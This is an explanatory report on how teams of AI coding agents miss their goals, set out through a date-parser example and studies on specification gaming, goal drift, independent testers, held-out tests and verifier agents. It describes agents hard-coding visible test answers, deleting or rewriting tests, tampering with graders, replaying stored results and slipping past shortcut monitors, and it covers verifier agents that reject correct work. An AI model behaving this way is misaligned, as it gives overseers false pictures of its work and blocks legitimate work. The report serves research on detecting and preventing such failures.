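# Hardening metrics and re-anchoring goals: two kinds of repair for teams of AI agents

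## Two ways an agent team can miss its goal

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a file editor or a search engine, reads the result and picks its next step. An agent team is several such agents, with separate roles or contexts, working on one task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how a team of 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents at the software company Cursor worked on a web browser for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code.

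Nobody can read code that fast, so the people who set the task tend to rely on a score, and a team can score well without doing what they wanted. The team may have found a way to score well without doing the work, or it may have worked honestly towards a goal that is no longer the one it was given. The first problem seems to call for better checks, and the second for reminding the team of its original goal. The rest of this report is about whether it matters which repair a team gets.

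### How work moves through a team

The brief is the goal and its constraints as the people who set the task first stated them. In a typical programming team, a planner reads the brief and divides it into parts. A coder writes the program, a tester writes and runs tests on it, and a reviewer reads the result and accepts it or sends it back. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and decides when the work is done. In a small team the planner can also be the orchestrator. Some teams have no orchestrator. Carlini, for example, let each agent pick whatever problem seemed most obvious to work on next. Lin's team had planners that created tasks, workers that completed them without considering the project as a whole, and a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

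Agents rarely pass all of their text to one another. Each has its own context window, the text its model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for the team feature of its programming tool, a new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and receives a prompt from the team lead, but does not receive the lead's conversation history. If the lead leaves a condition out of that prompt and it isn't written anywhere else, the teammate has no sign that it exists. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares this with human teams, in which one forgotten constraint sends later work off course and the damage multiplies with each handoff.

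A metric is a measurable stand-in for the goal, and people use it to judge the team's work. In programming, it is usually the share of tests passed. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected answer. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecBench* that once agents write more code than developers can review, developers end up overseeing the work only through the test suite. They treat the suite as a proxy for the specification, while the agents treat it as the target. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around them because he thought a team would solve the wrong problem unless its verifier was nearly perfect.

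### A date parser that passes its tests

In an invented example, a team of four agents is building a library that converts written dates to a standard form. The team has a planner that also acts as orchestrator, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The brief lists the formats the library must read and requires it to reject ambiguous dates such as 03/04/2025, which means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. The people who wrote the brief would rather get an error than a guess.

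The team reports that the library passes all 50 visible tests, the ones every agent on the team can read. The people who commissioned the library later write 40 more tests directly from the brief, and the library passes 22 of them (55 per cent).

In version A, the coder special-cased the visible tests. Its code compares each input with the fifty strings in the test file and returns the stored answer when one matches. Everything else goes to a crude parser that handles the most common formats. The coder's instructions included the rule on ambiguous dates the whole time.

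In version B, no agent took a shortcut. The planner's first note told the coder to reject ambiguous dates. After several handovers, this rule had become advice to take care with them, and some summaries later it had become an instruction to read them month first. The coder wrote a decent general parser that did this. A few of the tester's original tests then failed because they still expected an error. The tester, working from the latest summary, assumed these tests were outdated and rewrote them to expect a date.

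Both versions produce the same report and the same totals, but the eighteen failures would be spread across the formats in A and clustered on ambiguous dates in B.

### Gaming

Version A is a case of gaming, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the metric by means that do not serve the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a simulated agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the specification, not the learning algorithm. They point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face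 to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one.

"Reward hacking" sometimes means only exploiting a flawed reward during training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note a broader use that covers any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a model whose training is over, and this broader use fits a team at work. They count an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly.

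That definition is easy to apply but too broad here, because version B meets both conditions. Nobody intended the rewritten tests, and the team scored fifty out of fifty. Gaming in the strict sense requires exploitation, meaning that the score explains the behaviour. Only version A meets this condition. Its coder could not have special-cased tests it had never seen, whereas the library in B would still accept ambiguous dates if nobody had scored the team.

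*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates loopholes in flawed scoring rules, which call for a change in what earns reward, from loopholes in environments with too few constraints, which call for bug fixes and explicit limits. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The date parser has some of both problems. The fifty fixed strings cover little of the brief, and the coder could open the file that held them.

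The act alone also doesn't show whether an agent was gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could access the tests. They count hard-coded answers and most changes to the test files as reward hacking. They put a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed guess for large ones in a milder category, because it may be the agent's best effort. When Google's Gemini deleted the test script after passing, they attributed this to a habit of tidying up.

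### Goal drift

Version B is a case of goal drift, in which the agents' working goal gradually departs from the brief without the agents exploiting the metric. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original instruction-specified goal over time, and they stress that it can happen even when that goal was well specified at the start. They imagine a coding agent with permission to change only certain files, which keeps to those files at first but later strays into forbidden directories. They leave open what goes on inside the model. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating a system as if it had goals can help predict its behavior, and "working goal" is best read the same way, as an aid to prediction.

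A team of agents can drift in more ways than a single agent can. Each agent pursues a temporary subgoal, and Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, say that drift occurs when a subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. Their example is a verifier, an agent that accepts or rejects another agent's work. It keeps sending back answers that already satisfy the task because it gives too much weight to its own aim of admitting only answers beyond doubt. Each of these rejections is a false reject, where a check fails good work. In a false accept, a check passes bad work, as the reviewer did with the date parser.

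The date rule was lost in a narrower way, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call constraint drift. A safety-critical constraint loses its force as it passes through memory, delegation, communication and tool use, which they explicitly distinguish from reward hacking and specification gaming. The date rule is hardly safety-critical, but it can lose its force in the same way, even while it remains in the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a document that nobody may send outside the company without a security approval. A reviewer flags that the approval is missing. The next agent mentions it in the handover note as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the agent after that acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. Sun and colleagues distinguish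 information that is still available from information that still directs action. The advice to "take care with" ambiguous dates keeps the subject available but no longer requires the agent to reject those dates.

*Agent Drift* (2026) points out that drift occurs while the model's parameters stay fixed, which suggests that the cause lies in the text that agents accumulate and pass along. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents that held to their goal under pressure often adopted the drift of weaker agents when given those agents' records as context.

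### Inability and ambiguous briefs

A team can pass 50 of 50 visible tests and then only 22 of 40 hidden ones without having gamed or drifted. The coder may have known every rule and tried to follow them all, but been unable to handle two-digit years and month abbreviations correctly in cases the visible tests didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, which for the date parser is 1.00 − 0.55 = 0.45. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that this measure counts the whole gap as hacking, even though Zhao and colleagues report that most of it comes from features that fail in combination and that deliberate exploits are rare.

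Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted runs of one task. An agent must match six orders to delivery records, and its score is the share of orders within its chosen scope that it has marked complete. In the honest run, the agent records all six, gets three wrong and marks them all complete. In the second, it does three properly but marks all six complete. In the third, it does three properly and removes the others from the scope. All three runs score 1.0, though true progress in each is 0.5. A repair after the fact distinguishes the manipulated runs from the honest one. Clearing the unsupported marks in the second run, or restoring the missing orders in the third, lowers that run's score to 0.5, while the honest run's score stays at 1.0.

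Applied to the date parser, this repair would distinguish both versions from honest failure, because deleting the special cases in A or restoring the original tests in B lowers the visible score. It would not distinguish A from B. Kezendirane acknowledges that the labels describe behaviour and cannot be used to distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

An ambiguous brief is a different case, because it gives the team no settled goal to depart from. If the brief had asked only for sensible handling of unclear dates, reading them month first would be defensible, and the 40 later tests would check for a preference that nobody had written down. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) sorts a set of failures along similar lines. In a hand-off loss, the orchestrator had a piece of information but no other agent received it. In an elicitation gap, the orchestrator never obtained the information. In an implementation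 error, the agent doing the work had it and still went wrong. In one failure, the name of a data field, file_data, was lost on the way to the coding agent, so the resulting program looked for the document under three other names and never found it.

Misreading the goal falls between these cases. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) attributes the vast majority of failures to requirements that agents omitted, misread or did not verify properly, rather than to an inability to write correct code. A planner that misreads a clear brief at the start has not, strictly speaking, drifted, because it never understood the goal, but the remedy may well be the same as for drift.

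Ambiguity can also push an agent into gaming. Some EvilGenie problems have several valid answers, but the tests accept only one, chosen arbitrarily, so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding or changing the tests. Such an agent lacks an exit, a permitted way to stop and report that a task or test is broken. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built one into a coding task with a faulty test by letting the model enter a "bailout" command and submit nothing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of underspecified instructions, likewise records asking for clarification, refusing and deferring separately from acting on the wrong target.

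### Hardening and re-anchoring

Hardening means changing the checks so that a high score is harder to get without doing the work. One method is to have a person or agent other than the coder write the tests from the brief. Another is the held-out check, a test that the agents doing the work cannot see or edit. A team can also use an adversarial verifier, an agent instructed to look for reasons to reject the work.

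Re-anchoring means bringing the agents' working goal back to the brief. The simplest method is restatement, which shows the agents the brief again during the work or at each handover. Memory design keeps the goal and its constraints in a shared record that every agent consults and that no summary can overwrite. In orchestrator oversight, one agent compares work in progress with the brief and steps in when the work no longer follows it.

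The argument for matching the repair to the failure is that hardening changes what a high score requires, while re-anchoring changes what the agents are trying to do. In version A, held-out tests would make the table of fifty strings useless, so the coder would need a real parser to score well. Reminding the coder of the rule on ambiguous dates would not help, because it already has that rule. In version B, the coder lacks the rule, and a reminder would supply it. More tests from the same tester would only hold the coder more firmly to the wrong rule, because the tester is working from the same incomplete summary.

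This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt that the division is so clean. A test written from the original brief encodes the goal, so a drifted team that sees one such test fail might recover the rule on ambiguous dates. A reminder of what the users want might lead a coder that is gaming the metric to work honestly, or at least change its behaviour. *Agent Drift* draws a parallel between the two failures, since in both the agents satisfy some nearer objective while departing from what people meant. Some failures also have both causes at once. Experiments can test the hypothesis, because it predicts that the wrong repair should do clearly less than the right one. If restating the goal cured gaming as well as held-out tests do, or stricter checks brought drifted teams back as reliably as a reminder, there would be little point in diagnosing the failure before repairing it.

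## Independent test authors and held-out checks

A test suite is a weak check when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, or can read and edit them. Having another agent write the tests makes them less likely to repeat the coder's mistakes, and holding out some tests helps guard against code that passes only the tests the coder could see.

### Writing the tests from the brief

Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, describe how their company, HireNimbus, separates writing code from writing tests. An agent first turns a request into a contract, a specification that lists the desired behaviour, the business rules and the errors to expect. A further pass removes requirements that nobody asked for and rewrites ambiguous clauses, because later agents treat everything in the contract as mandatory. One agent then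 writes the code from the contract. Another receives the same contract, with no shared conversation history, and writes tests designed to break code it has not seen. When a test fails, an arbiter decides whether the cause is a bug, a gap or an ambiguity in the contract, or noise from the test environment. A bug goes back to the coding agent, but a gap or an ambiguity must first be corrected in the contract.

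For the date parser, the tester would receive the list of formats, the rule on ambiguous dates and the name of the function to call, but nothing the coder had written. The coder would not have permission to change the tests, nor the tester to change the library. These restrictions matter because agents sometimes edit tests they would otherwise fail. In ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, some agents deleted tests.

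*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adds two rules. Before the tester sees any code, the system freezes the tests written from the specification. The tester also reports defects without repairing them, because an agent that repairs the code then shares the coder's incentive to see it pass. Freezing the tests would have helped in version B of the date parser, where the tester's original tests were right but its later rewrite removed the rule on ambiguous dates.

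*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much seeing the code hurts a language model's ability to write tests that expose its faults. The researchers had five models write ten solutions each to problems from three standard collections of Python tasks. They kept solutions that ran but gave at least one wrong answer, excluding any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests. For each task, they then chose the solution whose fault was hardest to expose. The models wrote tests for these faulty programs given the task description, the code, or both. In another set of runs, they wrote the tests in a continuing conversation where the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier answer. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

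Tests written from the description alone caught about 25 per cent of the faults, while tests written with the faulty code in view caught about 14 per cent. Every model did worse when it could see the code, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Models given both the code and the description did only 1.9 points better than models given the code alone, which suggests that they relied on the code to decide what behaviour was correct.

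Instructions to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check the tests afterwards did not remove the difference, and neither did writing more tests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and instructions to check its own work, and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered faulty behaviour less frequently than the others. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference lies in the expected answers, although they did not measure these directly. If a test's expected answer contains the coder's mistake, the test will pass even when it runs the faulty line.

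The advantage held up with poorer task descriptions. On one of the three collections, tests written from vaguer or less complete descriptions still caught 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code and the full description. Even so, a detection rate of 25 per cent means that three in four faults were missed. The selection favoured hard faults, which lowers this rate, and the programs were short. The faults were also honest mistakes, so these results concern shared error, not gaming.

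Sion and April compared testers on larger programs and with a stronger coder, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The programs were three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. The coder wrote each service and tests for it. A second copy of the same model, in a fresh context, then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and later with the code in view. Every program the coder wrote was correct, so Sion and April measured the tests on 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services. The coder's tests caught 85.1 per cent of these faults and the fresh tester's caught 95.4 per cent. The difference was statistically significant in a comparison they had registered before running it, but it rests on few faults. The two did equally well on 34 of the 46, the fresh tester did better on 11 and the coder did better on one.

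One of their results seems to conflict with the earlier study. A fresh tester that had the code from the start caught 93.7 per cent of the planted faults, slightly more than the 90.6 per cent caught by one that had only the specification. This is probably because the code it was given was correct, so the expected answers it took from the code were correct too. Konstantinou and colleagues gave their testers only faulty programs. A team doesn't know in advance whether its code is correct, which is a reason to write at least the first set of tests without looking at the code.

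The coder implemented some subtle rules correctly but never tested them, so a later change that broke one would have passed every test it had written. One such rule was that the key that prevents a double payment belongs to the user, not to a single login session. Two planted faults tied this key, or a similar marker, to the session. The coder's tests caught neither fault in any of the five runs, while the fresh tester caught them in 6 of 10 opportunities. Testers working from the specification alone also raised at least one open question about it in 91.1 per cent of runs, which is useful when the specification itself is flawed.

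### The coder and tester in finite element analysis

Better tests need not lead to better programs, because the coder still has to act on them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined the finished programs for 17 tasks from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces.

In the coder-tester trial, both agents received the specification and kept separate histories. The tester received each version of the program in compiled form, so it could run the program but not read the source. It wrote tests from the specification and carried them over from one version to the next. After each round, it sent the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. The coder could run its own code at most three times before handing over a version,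 and only the tester could approve the final one.

One run shows how this helped. The coder's first program reproduced a known mathematical solution with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. The tester tried other loads and ways of dividing the structure, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. The coder used its comments to correct one calculation, which left four failures. Further tests showed that moving the whole boundary by a fixed amount gave the wrong displacement inside. The coder traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of the tester's accumulated tests and the independent evaluation.

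With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as coder and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was 97.6 per cent, and the estimated chance that all three would succeed was 88.8 per cent. When the models swapped roles, the figures were 91.8 and 84.7 per cent. The two measures can differ widely, since a task solved in three of five trials scores 100 per cent on "at least one" and 10 per cent on "all three".

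Hamdi and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and it does not isolate the effect of separating the roles. Working alone, Astra and Fable reached 68.8 and 79.4 per cent on the "all three" measure, but they had to write the program in a single response without running it, while the coder-tester teams could run and revise their code. The best single agent that could also do this used a different model, Claude Opus 5, and reached 78.8 per cent. Hamdi and colleagues did not match the computing used by single agents and teams, and they recommend a comparison that does. Some of the improvement may come from more attempts at finding errors.

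The testers also approved wrong programs. No program could be submitted without the tester's approval, so every submission that failed the independent evaluation was a false accept. As testers, Fable made 6 false accepts in 85 submissions and Astra made 10 in 85.

A team also cannot assume that its best coder is its best tester. In a separate exercise, a generated test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the broken ones. Fable led all 15 models at writing programs, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests succeeded, against 82.6 per cent of Astra's. The exercise did not predict the better pairing, however. The team with Fable as tester finished ahead by four programs out of 85, a difference too small to need an explanation.

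### What separate agents still share

Giving the coder and the test author separate histories removes one way for the coder's mistakes to reach the tests. However, the two agents still work from the same brief and may run on the same model.

Suppose a coder misreads one rule in ten. If a tester independently misreads one rule in ten, both will misread the same rule at most 1 per cent of the time. If the tester shares half of the coder's misreadings, this rises to 5 per cent. Separate roles are still worth having in that case, but they catch far fewer mistakes than the same number of independent agents would.

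When a single agent writes both the code and the tests, nothing keeps an error in one out of the other. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 programs that such agents had submitted and that then failed an independent evaluation. In 28.5 per cent of cases, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. One agent, for example, misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. In 12 per cent of cases, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the code. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the cases and often disagreed before a final model settled each one. A coder without permission to edit tests can't change them to fit its code, but a separate tester running on the same model might still misread the parameter.

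There is little evidence that using a different model for the tester helps. When Sion and April replaced their fresh Claude tester with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, detection fell from 95.4 to 85.1 per cent, no better than the coder's own tests. They compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester on these tasks. Hamdi and colleagues always paired models from different companies, so they had no same-model team for comparison. Shared failures were a problem before language models. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail together.

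Testers who work from the same brief as the coder can miss errors even when they make no mistakes themselves. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their separation of coder and tester "is not formal independence". In one case, their agents built a payment service whose contract covered simple payments well, and the code passed the independently written tests after two rounds. It later turned out that the service did not subtract deposits customers had paid outside the online payment system, and did not apply discounts correctly to the final amount. The contract had left out the rules for these cases, so the coder had not implemented them and the tester had no reason to check them. Sengupta and colleagues are the company's founders and engineers and were reporting on their own system, so they had little reason to invent this failure.

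Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that a description written from faulty code still carries the fault, even if the tester never sees the code. A summary that the coder writes for the tester has the same problem. An independent tester therefore needs the original brief from the people who set the task, because tests written from a plan that has drifted from that brief will enforce the drift.

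### What held-out checks measure

In a held-out design, the agents can run a visible set of tests while they work, and a separate process runs a hidden set after they finish. Both sets should come from the same specification. If their program scores well on the visible tests but poorly on the hidden ones, the visible score overstates how well the program meets the specification.

Zhao and colleagues calculate this gap as the difference in pass rates, which is 0.45 for the date parser. Sion and April define it as the probability of passing every visible test minus the probability of passing every hidden test. The parser's gap is then 1, because it passes every visible test but not every hidden one. This stricter measure suits deciding whether to release a program, while the difference in pass rates gives a better idea of how much of the work is missing.

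Zhao and colleagues used 30 substantial software-building tasks and found that high scores on visible tests overstated compliance with the specification most on the longer tasks. Sion and April, summarising this work, say that this gap grows with the size of the code. Most of the gap comes from features that fail in combination, and visible tests that check features one at a time miss many of these failures. Longer programs have more features that must work together, so the gap can grow without any agent gaming the tests.

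A program that passes the visible tests may also pass the hidden ones, and when it fails them, the hidden tests may be flawed. In the main study by Sion and April, the coder's programs passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. In their pilot on 20 short problems, one program passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, but the hidden tests required a particular response to a negative input that the specification did not mention.

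Gabor and colleagues tested how well hidden tests identify gaming. In EvilGenie, a set of 154 difficult programming problems, they held out a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to 10 per problem, without telling the agents. They then ran three commercial coding agents and reviewed the suspicious solutions by hand. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, their percentages correspond to nine solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest attempts that each failed one hidden test, two were gaming, and three used a shortcut that worked for many inputs but did not solve the general problem.

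The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude's shortcut solutions passed every test, visible and hidden, because the original tests covered the problem poorly and the hidden ones came from the same pool. Some attempts at hard-coding failed the visible tests too, so they didn't show up as a gap between visible and hidden results. However, no hard-coded solution to an unambiguous problem passed the full hidden set. Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to what a language model could detect by reading the solutions, but they consider them a reasonable first filter for outright gaming. Neither conclusion is firm, because the set they used to compare detectors had only 12 confirmed cases.

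Even an honest agent needs hidden tests, because it tends to stop working once the visible ones pass. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 69 long programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. In 52 per cent of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. In one task, an agent's web-page layout program passed every visible test but gave the wrong size to floats, the boxes that text flows around. The visible tests included only 2 on floats, compared with 22 in the hidden tests.

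### Keeping the answers out of reach

A held-out test does little good if agents can find its answers elsewhere or change how the system records the score. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied this problem while training its own models to fix bugs in real software projects. The team had already hardened the environment by removing later changes that might reveal the fix from each project's history and by cutting off internet access for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed the agents' runs for shortcuts and compared success rates.

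Across all runs, the agents passed the tests 59.99 per cent of the time. The pass rate was 47.29 per cent when an agent tampered with the expected answers and 41.47 per cent when it tampered with the grading software. The most common shortcut was fitting the code too closely to the visible tests. This happened in 30 per cent of runs, which had a pass rate of 51.62 per cent. Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.32 per cent of runs, but those runs had a pass rate of 72.34 per cent.

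The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that hardening removed much of the advantage of the shortcuts the team had anticipated, while agents could still benefit from looking for answers outside the task. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing, and that alone would produce low success rates. Comparing these results with results on the same tasks before hardening would distinguish between the two explanations.

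The team also monitored the agents' commands, file access and network use during training, and reduced the reward for runs that matched a list of suspicious patterns. It added patterns as agents found new shortcuts. On three sets of test problems, the average share of tasks that agents passed using a shortcut the monitor detected fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share they passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The same kind of monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so some of the rise in passes without a detected shortcut could come from agents that had learned to use shortcuts the monitor missed.

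Zeng and colleagues designed their grading system assuming that the submitted code might be hostile. After each step, the grader copies the agent's files into a separate container and rebuilds the program from source. It then runs the program, which does not have permission to read the expected answers or write to the score. If some tests fail to run, the step scores zero, so an agent gains nothing by preventing a test from starting. For tasks about speed, the grader generates new inputs during grading and uses different ones to check correctness and measure time.

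The developers came up with many of these measures by attacking their own early graders. In one attack, a submission replayed stored results and appeared to make a cryptographic function 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The grader now varies the inputs on every timed call. Because the developers devised these attacks themselves, the examples show which weaknesses they closed but not how often agents would have found them.

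Zeng and colleagues also try to make the hidden tests fair. Each step's instructions and tests come from the same existing material, such as a published language standard or the recorded behaviour of an older program. An agent could fairly object to a hidden test that required something it was never told, and the shared source leaves much less room for such tests. The tests check the program's external behaviour almost exclusively, so an unusual but correct design can pass. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice.

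### How many tests, and how many bad ones

Crude gaming is easy to catch with a few hidden tests. The date parser passes 55 per cent of tests drawn from the brief. If the results are independent, its chance of passing ten such tests in a row is 0.55¹⁰, or about 1 in 400.

The more often a gamed program gives the right answer, the harder it is to catch. A program that is right on 90 per cent of unseen inputs would pass 10 independent hidden tests, the maximum in EvilGenie, with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Reducing that probability below 0.01 takes 44 tests, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097.

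The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often are not. If the program fails only on very large inputs, and the test author never thought to include any, then 44 tests are no better than 10. Some of the shortcut solutions in EvilGenie passed this way. Tests chosen to cover each rule in the brief are more useful than the same number drawn from a narrow pool.

Adding tests also raises the chance that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each test has a 0.02 probability of containing an error that rejects correct work. A correct program then fails at least one of 10 tests with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, and at least one of 44 with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 0.59. If one failure were enough to reject a program, the set of 44 tests that almost eliminates false accepts would also reject most correct programs.

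Allowing a few failures helps only partly. If the team accepts any program that fails no more than two of the 44 tests, the probability of rejecting correct work drops from 59 to about 6 per cent. But the gamed program's probability of passing rises from 1 to about 17 per cent, assuming all its tests are sound. It is usually better to investigate each failure and discard the test if it contradicts the brief or goes beyond it.

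An error rate of 2 per cent is realistic. Sion and April found that between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of their verifiers' tests wrongly failed a correct reference program, mostly because they required behaviour that the specification had left open. Their most thorough tester had the lowest of these rates but would still have blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs. However, the error rate predicts blocking less closely than the arithmetic suggests. The GPT-5.5 tester had the highest error rate but blocked no correct programs, possibly because the coder's programs happened to handle the open points as its tests required.

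Those figures correct for another error, which Sion and April found only after their runs. The software that ran the tests called some of them incorrectly, so they failed on every program. Before the correction, the most thorough tester had blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. In one run, the coder identified the problem, explained that the tests were raising the error and left its program unchanged. It could do this because the procedure let it reject a test result that contradicted the specification. This is a form of exit, without which the easiest way to pass a broken test is to break the program.

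Widely used test sets have the same weakness. In 2024, OpenAI had people check a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection drawn from real software projects. According to Zeng and colleagues, the annotators flagged 61.1 per cent of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3 per cent for underspecified problem statements. These are percentages of tasks, not of individual tests, so a task with many tests may have been flagged because of a single bad one.

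Bad tests can be hard to recognise. The Qwen Team found tests that checked features unrelated to the stated task, and others that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. An unusually large share of the training tasks that its agents almost never solved had unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Repeated failure is therefore a reason to inspect the test as well as the coder. The team built an agent to inspect the tasks. Given the correct solution, it scored 81 out of 100 at judging whether tests matched their instructions and 91 at judging whether the instructions were clear. The score combines how many of the problem cases the agent finds with how often its findings are right.

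### How feedback uses up a held-out set

A hidden test works because nobody shapes the code to fit it. Each time the coder sees its results on the hidden tests and tries again, it shapes the code a little more to fit them, even if it never reads one.

The gamed program that is right on 90 per cent of inputs has a 35 per cent chance of passing 10 hidden tests. If the coder submits five such programs that fail on different inputs, and learns only whether each one passed, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 per cent. With 44 tests, that chance is about 5 per cent after five submissions and about 39 per cent after fifty. The chance rises because the coder keeps trying, not because the programs improve. In practice, successive versions resemble one another and fail on many of the same inputs, which makes a lucky pass less likely.

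More detailed feedback makes a hidden test set lose its value sooner. A program that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fails, on average, one of 10 hidden tests. If the coder receives the input that caused the failure, it can add a special case for that input. The program then passes every hidden test but is still wrong on nearly 10 per cent of other inputs. Withholding all details, however, also slows down an honest coder, who would use the failing input to find and fix the underlying error.

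Sion and April compromise by returning the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated, while withholding the test code and allowing at most three rounds. Hamdi and colleagues return comments and the names of failing tests. In both studies, a separate set of tests, not used for feedback, determined the final result. Liang and colleagues make the same separation in their survey of test generation, keeping the results of an independent evaluation from the agent that produces the work. A team that wants useful feedback and a trustworthy final score needs three sets of tests: one that the coder can see, one that the tester uses to find faults, and one that the team runs only at the end.

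If the final set does influence another round of work, the team should replace it. Writing each test by hand is a lot of work, but for some tasks a program can generate new ones. For the date parser, a script could pick a random date, write it in one of the formats listed in the brief, and compare the library's answer with the original date. To test the rule on ambiguous dates, it could pick a day and a month that are different numbers, both 12 or lower, write the date in numerals, and expect an error. Special-casing every earlier failure would barely help a coder pass a new set.

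## Agents that review other agents' work

Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A verifier agent can read the work and compare it with the brief, so it may notice a problem that no test covers. But its verdict is a model's judgement, which superficial features of the other agent's text can sway. A reviewer that starts out strict can also stop checking after a few rounds.

### What a verifier agent does

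To check the date parser, the orchestrator could give an adversarial verifier the original brief and the finished library, but not the coder's account of the work. The verifier would then look for an input on which the library breaks the brief. To reject the library, it must name the input, the result the brief requires and the result the library returns. A script then runs the library on that input. If the library returns the result the verifier named, it goes back to the coder. Otherwise, the rejection doesn't count. In version A, a few dates outside the fifty visible tests would probably be enough to reject the library. In version B, the verifier would need only 03/04/2025, provided its copy of the brief still contains the rule on ambiguous dates.

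A reviewing agent's verdict can control more than whether work is sent back for revision. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes programming systems in which a model judge ranks candidate programs before anyone runs them, decides when an agent should stop, and chooses between merging a change and asking a person to review it. If the judge accepts bad work, other agents build on it, while a false reject adds at least one more round and does more harm if the coder breaks a correct program to satisfy the judge.

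Strict instructions can reduce false accepts but cause many false rejects. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct program and one faulty one. The models had to judge whether each program met the written requirement, using only the requirement and the code. One prompt asked for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no.

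On the largest of three task collections, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when asked only for a yes or no answer. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones, 88 per cent of all the correct programs. The longest prompt thus added about 14 false rejects for each false accept it avoided, on a set where half the programs were faulty. If only one program in ten were faulty, the ratio would be about 126 to 1. The longest prompt is worth using only if a false accept does more harm than that many false rejects.

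The effect depends on the model. On a different collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejects rose from 26 to 36 per cent as its false accepts fell from 2.4 to 0.6 per cent. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation made it more lenient. All five models are well behind current ones, so the error rates may be out of date. The prompts also asked for the verdict before the reasons, so the models could not use their explanations to reach a verdict. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which judges did better when they analysed the code first.

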